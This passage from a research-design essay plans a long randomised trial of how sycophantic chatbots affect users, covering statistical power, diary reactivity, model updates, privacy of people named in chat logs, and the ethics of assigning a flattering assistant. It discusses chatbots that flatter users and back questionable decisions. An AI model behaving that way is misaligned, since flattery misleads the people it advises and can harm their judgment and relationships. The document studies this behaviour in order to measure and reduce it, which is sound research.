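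Testing whether an effect grows requires a separate sample-size calculation. The researchers would compare each person's change from month 1 to month 6. The variance of that change is 2 × (1 − ρ) times the variance of a single answer, where ρ is the correlation between the two months. If ρ is 0.6, detecting growth of 0.1 SD takes 15.68 × 0.8 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,250 people per group. The full sample would be more than large enough.

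### Surveys that change the people who answer them

*Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that answering the same questions many times can alter the answers. Over one week of diaries from 706 US adults, response times fell by 32%. Part of this is harmless practice, but in another study the share of implausibly fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 surveys in seven days. People also tend to report more negative feelings in their first few surveys than later, for no apparent reason. Researchers running a trial without a comparison group could mistake this drop for an improvement.

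The proposed diary would ask three short sets of questions a day for seven days, 21 in all, followed by a break of several weeks. A few practice days in the first month would reduce the initial exaggeration in people's answers. Stone and colleagues also recommend tracking missed surveys as they happen and accounting for the day of the study in the analysis.

The period a question covers also matters. Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, had 315 adults wear a motion sensor on the thigh for a week and report their activity five times a day. One group, chosen at random, described the past two hours and the other the past five minutes. Over the week, the two-hour reports drifted away from the sensor readings, but the researchers found no such drift in the five-minute reports. The diary should therefore ask about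 mood in the present moment. A question about consulting friends has to cover the whole day, because most people do this too rarely for a five-minute window to catch it. The diary doesn't need to ask about chatbot use, because the logs record it.

Answering questions can also change people's behaviour. Someone who reports each evening whom they asked for advice may start ringing friends more often. This cancels out of the comparison if it happens equally in both groups, but if the questions mainly help people whose chatbot flatters them, the trial would underestimate the harm. Asking less often may not be enough to prevent this. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* found that people's clarity about their emotions increased over the study however often the researchers prompted them.

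Researchers can measure this influence by randomising the surveys as well. Of the 7,000 participants, 2,000 would keep diaries, 4,000 would answer only the monthly surveys, and 1,000 would answer nothing between the first month and the end of the sixth. With 20% dropout, researchers could detect an overall influence of the surveys as small as about 0.11 SD by comparing the last group with everyone else. A change in the difference between the two chatbots would have to reach about 0.21 SD to be detected.

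### Model updates and other chatbots

If the model behind the assistant changes in month four, that may cause changes in participants in month five. A team with its own assistant can keep one version throughout, but after six months it may seem dated compared with the chatbots that participants' friends use. The team could instead update both groups on the same day and put a fixed set of test questions to both versions every week to detect any jump in sycophancy. Starting people in batches over several months would also help, because an update would reach some in their second month and others in their fifth.

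Participants will also use other chatbots. In a pilot for *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people abandoned the search button the researchers had provided and went to Google. Blocking other services for six months would make the study less like ordinary life. It would be better to record their use with a browser extension that, like the one in that study, shows people which web addresses it has logged and lets them delete any.

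When participants also use chatbots outside the study, the groups become more alike. If people hold 30% of their conversations elsewhere, the difference in exposure falls by 30%, and the effect probably falls by about as much. Detecting an effect 0.7 times as large takes about twice as many people (1 ÷ 0.7² ≈ 2). The main analysis should still compare everyone by assigned group, because people may turn to another chatbot when their assigned one has disagreed with them.

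### Other people in the logs

If a participant tells the chatbot about a quarrel with his sister, the log may contain her name, her habit of arriving late and anything else he says about her, even though she never agreed to take part in the study. Removing names gives only limited protection, because a relative could still recognise the quarrel.

The safest approach is to keep as little text as possible. Software could score each conversation inside a secure system, save the scores and delete the text within days. Researchers would read only the sample for the reliability check, after software had removed names and places, and would publish no quotations. The consent form should name any company whose model processes the messages, as Jain and colleagues' form did.

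Participants should be able to withhold a conversation, as they could in that study. But they may withhold the most personal ones, where sycophancy could matter most. Software that scores conversations before participants review them could keep a withheld conversation's score and delete its text, provided participants agreed to this at the start. Consent can also be more detailed than a single tick box. In a Swiss experiment on donating chatbot questions, *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), some participants could choose which data they shared, for what purpose, and where and for how long the researchers stored it.

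### Assigning a sycophantic chatbot for months

In the three-week trial, researchers instructed a chatbot to support people who were considering questionable decisions. Doing the same for six months would be hard to justify when the reason for the trial is that researchers suspect harm. Comparing the default chatbot with a less flattering version avoids most of this problem, because nobody receives more flattery than they otherwise would. However, the difference between the groups would be smaller, so the trial would need a much larger sample.

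Among 7,000 people over six months, some will face a crisis whichever version of the chatbot they use, and a less agreeable version might handle a desperate person worse. Velez and colleagues built a system that alerted the team immediately to unsafe conversations. A longer trial would need a similar system, with trained staff to respond to the alerts. It should also have an independent board that sees the results by group and can stop the trial under rules set in advance.

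Participants can't know which version of the assistant they have, but the consent form could tell them that its style of giving advice may vary and that the study concerns its effects on opinions and relationships. At the end, the researchers should explain the difference and offer everyone the less sycophantic version. Akbulut and colleagues told all participants, including those who had left early, which condition they had been in and let them ask for their data to be deleted.

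### Cheaper designs

Few teams could afford all of this, but smaller studies can answer some of the same questions.

| Design | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diary only | Do people feel lonelier or surer of themselves after a day of heavier use? | No record of what the chatbot wrote, and no random assignment |
| Panel with donated logs | How often do users meet sycophancy, and does more of it come before a change in attitude? | Life events can affect both, and donors are unusual |
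| Browser extension that edits replies | Does less sycophancy in people's own chatbot change them? | Misses phone apps |

A diary study costs the least and suits effects that appear within hours or days. It could show that people ask friends for advice less often on days when they have asked a chatbot, but not whether they would have asked a friend if the chatbot had been unavailable.

Donated chat logs can go back years. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants used their right under European data protection law to request their ChatGPT histories and gave them to the researchers. The files record when each message was written and which model replied, so researchers can see when a user's chatbot changed. If participants also complete several surveys, researchers could use a cross-lagged model to test whether a month with unusually many sycophantic replies precedes a rise in certainty.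 But donors differ from other users. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 Character.AI users donated their chats. People who had used chatbots for longer and confided in them more were more likely to donate, while heavier users and those with higher well-being were less likely to.

An extension that edits replies is the only one of the three that allows random assignment. *Social-Annotate* (2026) describes a tool that can rewrite social media posts in the user's browser, with or without the user knowing. A similar tool could soften the praise in a chatbot's replies while people kept their usual assistant, with its memory of them. It would have to work fast enough to go unnoticed, and it would break whenever the chatbot's company redesigned its page. The chatbot's record would also still contain the original reply, so the chatbot might later refer to praise the user never saw.

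With about 1,100 recruits, an extension trial could detect a difference of 0.19 SD. It would make sense to run the panel with donated logs first, because if most users encounter sycophancy only a few times a year, even a trial with 7,000 people would probably detect no effect. In that case, the money would be better spent studying the minority who encounter it every day.
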